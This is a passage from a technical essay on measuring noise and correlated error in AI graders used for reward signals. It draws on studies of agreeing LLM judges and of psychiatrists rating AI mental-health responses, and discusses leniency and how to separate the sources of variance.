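The nine models are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar models would never raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time instead of the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent.

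On another set, with only two possible labels, the nine models had an alpha of 0.58. By the Spearman–Brown formula, their average would have a reliability of 0.92 and an SNR of 12. But their majority vote was right on 88.7% of items, and the best single model was right on 91.2%.

Some of these "errors" are on items that people also disagree about. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) therefore compares 32 models with the whole distribution of human labels on the same three tasks. The panel's average label frequencies were as close to that distribution as the frequencies from 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human labels per item. Measured by how varied the models' errors were, the panel was worth 4.2 to 6.5 people. A panel's effective size thus depends on what it is supposed to reproduce, but all these figures are far below 32.

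Choosing graders from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models on true and false claims. If two graders have false-positive rates p₁ and p₂, they both accept a false claim at the rate:

p₁ × p₂ + error correlation × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two graders each have a false-positive rate of 10% and the correlation between their errors is 0.36, their rate of shared false positives is 4.2%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this rate to 3.3%, but so does reducing both false-positive rates to 8%. In the experiment, which used simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The rate of shared false positives fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and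 with a second type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more similar among more accurate models. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

The evidence closest to rubric-based rewards comes from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). The paper compares three inexpensive language models with Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities for the permitted answers, on about 5,000 rubric judgments. On all seven data sets with rating scales, the graders agreed more with each other than with the human labels. On HelpSteer2, for example, the average quadratic kappa was 0.66 between graders but 0.31 between graders and human labels. A kappa of 0.66 converts to an SNR of 1.9, but the human labels reflect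 only part of that signal.

They also took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of those data sets. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96% of their verdicts on these cases, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent.

Not all of this is harmful error. The graders mostly scored lower than people did, but a difference in leniency cancels within a prompt group if it is the same for every response. Jev made 72 confident errors on cases that several people had rated, and those people had disagreed with each other on 62 of them.

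Averaging can even make a reward worse if the part of the ratings that graders share is negatively associated with the goal. Hardy and Kim found that AI models' ratings of mathematics lessons were more closely related to each other than to experts' ratings, and were often negatively associated with how much students learned. Combining the models made the mismatch worse. Averaging reduces the models' separate errors, so a negative association becomes stronger.

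### Why consistency with oneself says nothing about repeated error

An error that a grader repeats every time is part of that grader's average score, so regrading can't expose it. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three open-weight models grade the same material three times with identical instructions and settings. One task was to decide whether a summary was consistent with its source article. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on consistent and inconsistent summaries:

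| Grader | Alpha across runs | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, no sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Consistency was lower when the models compared chatbot conversations, with alphas of 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the comparisons.

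In the last column of the table, the grader always picks its most likely output, so it agrees with itself perfectly. That agreement would convert to an infinite SNR, but the grader's accuracy doesn't improve. Haldar and Hockenmaier describe the change as a loss of performance, though the differences are no larger than the ordinary variation between runs.

The table also shows that the graders repeat many of their errors. If a grader's errors were independent between runs, alpha would equal the squared correlation between its marks and the truth, which can't exceed Youden's J (twice the balanced accuracy minus one). J is 0.18, 0.40 and 0.59 for the three models, and all three alphas are well above these limits. Some of the excess may come from wrong human labels, but even then the grader is repeating the same disagreement with the label across runs.

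A high alpha between runs doesn't show that a grader is accurate, though a low one still shows that it is noisy. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed answers to difficult multiple-choice science questions, with 50 answers per question. GPT-4.1, now an old model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases that answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate.

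Graders can also be consistent because they overlook what matters. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited texts to change either their meaning or only their style. Seven AI graders scored 0.945 on ignoring changes of style but only 0.319 on responding to changes of meaning. They usually detected when a claim became broader, but largely missed when it became more definite.

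### Three psychiatrists

Low agreement can also mislead, because graders may disagree for good reasons. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages. After a 90-minute calibration session, they used eight five-point scales with detailed descriptions of every level. The pooled ICC was 0.269, which converts to an SNR of 0.37. Agreement was lowest on "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", a scale for how clearly the response stated the AI's limits and recommended professional help. The ICC on that scale was 0.087 and alpha was −0.203.

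In interviews, the psychiatrists described different approaches. Rater A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and Rater B asked whether it would encourage the person to seek help. Rater C stressed cultural context, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few responses did, and C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for boundaries. Of the 170 responses that A gave a 4 for boundaries, C gave 163 a 2.

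Jafari and colleagues state that about 27% of the variance reflects true differences between responses and that the remaining 73% "reflects rater disagreement and measurement error". That is a fair reading of the ICC, but the 73% combines leniency, stable opinions about particular responses, and slips. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so nobody can separate the last two. Elsewhere they go further and say the disagreement is principled and not measurement error. The interviews and C's scores support this for boundaries, but they don't show how much of the 73% principled disagreement explains.

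We can roughly estimate how much of the variance comes from differences in the graders' leniency. Their average boundaries scores were 3.82, 3.54 and 2.13, which have a variance of 0.82. If we combine this with the ICC and alpha, and assume that alpha's distance is the squared difference, leniency accounts for about 72% of the variance and differences between responses for about 9%, which leaves 19% for everything else. Without the differences in leniency, the ICC would be about 0.3 instead of 0.087.

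Having one psychiatrist rate each prompt group would therefore remove most of this disagreement, but it wouldn't settle which standard is right. If that psychiatrist were C, the responses within most groups would receive nearly identical scores, so those groups would produce little or no update.

Differences in leniency also explain the negative alpha. Alpha falls below zero whenever the raters' averages are far enough apart, even if the raters rank the responses similarly. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative value to mean that when one rater scored high, the others scored low, but the positive ICC shows that the ratings tended, weakly, to rise and fall together.

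Some of the evidence for coherent frameworks is weaker than it looks. The study concludes that C saw the most potential harm because C gave the highest scores on the two harm scales. But in the published rubric, a 5 on those scales means no foreseeable harm or no harmful content, so by that rubric C saw the least harm.

### Whose standard should the reward follow?

Suppose that, with leniency removed, the variance in experts' scores has three parts. The average standard of all experts accounts for 0.30, each expert's stable departures from it for 0.45, and slips for 0.25. Two experts' scores then have an ICC of 0.30, but the SNR depends on what the developer wants to reward:

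| The reward should follow | Who grades | Signal | Noise | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average standard | One expert, chosen at random | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| The average standard | The average of ten experts | 0.30 | 0.07 | 4.3 |
| Expert A's standard | Expert A | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 |

The experts' differences are noise if the reward should follow their average standard, and adding experts reduces that noise. But if the reward should follow A's standard, A's departures from the average are signal, and adding other experts dilutes it. Even the average of unlimited other experts would correlate with A's standard at only √(0.30 / 0.75) = 0.63.

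Jafari and colleagues object that averaging ratings produces a standard nobody holds. If A gives a response 4 for boundaries and C gives it 2, the average is 3. The rubric describes a 3 as a response with a partial disclaimer that is still somewhat too directive, which is neither expert's opinion. They recommend asking experts to state their approach before rating, and keeping each approach's ratings separate.

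Averaging is easier to justify in training than this example suggests, because training uses differences between responses. A response that both recommends professional help and says it comes from an AI could satisfy A and C, and so get a high average. Averaging fails when meeting one expert's standard means violating another's. The developer then has to choose between the standards, either directly or by setting the weights in the average.

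### Noise that varies between responses

One coefficient can also hide large differences in noise between responses. Suppose the insurer's pool contains easy drafts, which graders misjudge 2% of the time, and hard ones, which they misjudge 40% of the time. Half the drafts of each kind are good, and the errors are independent:

| Drafts | Share of pool | Error rate | Kappa | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
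| Easy | 80% | 2% | 0.92 | 12 |
| Hard | 20% | 40% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| All | 100% | 9.6% | 0.75 | 2.9 |

A grader with an error rate of 6.8% on every draft would also have a kappa of 0.75. The difference matters in group-relative training, because the grader that errs mostly on hard drafts gives a reward that is almost pure noise for an appeal that produces only hard drafts.

The psychiatrists disagreed most on some of the most serious cases. On the five-point scales, ratings differed from their average by 0.60 points for responses about suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for responses about ADHD. Disagreement also depended on which AI had written the response. For ratings of boundaries, the difference was 0.92 points for GPT-5 and 0.76 for Grok-4. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) notes more generally that a grader's error rates can depend on what it reads, so a developer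 can't assume that rates measured on one AI agent hold for another.

A grader's stated confidence only partly shows where the noise is. On six of the seven rating-scale data sets that Rao and Callison-Burch used, Jev made more of its errors when it was less confident. But the other graders were most likely to repeat Jev's errors when Jev was most confident. Sending only the uncertain cases to a second grader would therefore miss many shared errors.

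### Telling the cases apart

Repeated gradings and gold labels can together separate the sources of variance. Take the example from the start of this section, and suppose the 0.30 of own error consists of 0.20 from each grader's stable opinions and 0.10 from chance. A developer can then compare three covariances:

| Scores compared | What they have in common | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Same grader, two gradings | Quality, shared error, the grader's stable opinions | 0.90 |
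| Two different graders | Quality, shared error | 0.70 |
| A grader and gold labels | Quality | 0.40 |

The total variance is 1, so chance accounts for 1 − 0.90 = 0.10, stable opinions for 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 and shared error for 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. The first two comparisons need no gold labels, but they can't separate quality from shared error. The calculation assumes that the gold labels use the same scale as the rewards and that shared error is unrelated to quality. The true ratio of quality to all error is 0.67, but an estimate from 100 exact gold labels would have a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 1.2.

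Gold labels from another AI model may contain the same errors as the graders, so shared error can again look like quality. Unrelated mistakes in the labels are less serious, because they leave the covariance unchanged on average. But if the developer subtracts the labels from the scores, each mistake appears in every grader's error and looks like shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that two sets of labels with unrelated mistakes avoid this problem, for instance one from a program that checks answers and one from a separate AI model.

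Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that needs no labels. They ask graders about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two graders accept both claims, they must share an error. In the paper's tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone could prove that at least 11% were. The check misses shared errors when both graders consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

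The most useful data for identifying different standards are second gradings of the same responses by the same person. If grader C again gives a response a 2 for boundaries a month later, the score reflects C's standard rather than a slip. Without second gradings, a developer can still test whether a person's grading habits on one half of the items also appear on the other half. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) did this with ratings of emotional situations and found that people's departures from the consensus were largely consistent.

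The rating form can also create disagreement by forcing people to choose one answer when they consider several reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) separates this effect from slips and real differences in interpretation by modelling the set of answers each person would accept.

Results from all these checks should be broken down by type of response, with enough gold labels for the rare and difficult types. But where experts hold different standards, someone has to choose a standard before gold labels can exist. For example, the developer has to decide whether a response must say that it comes from an AI before anyone can measure the error in the boundaries scores.
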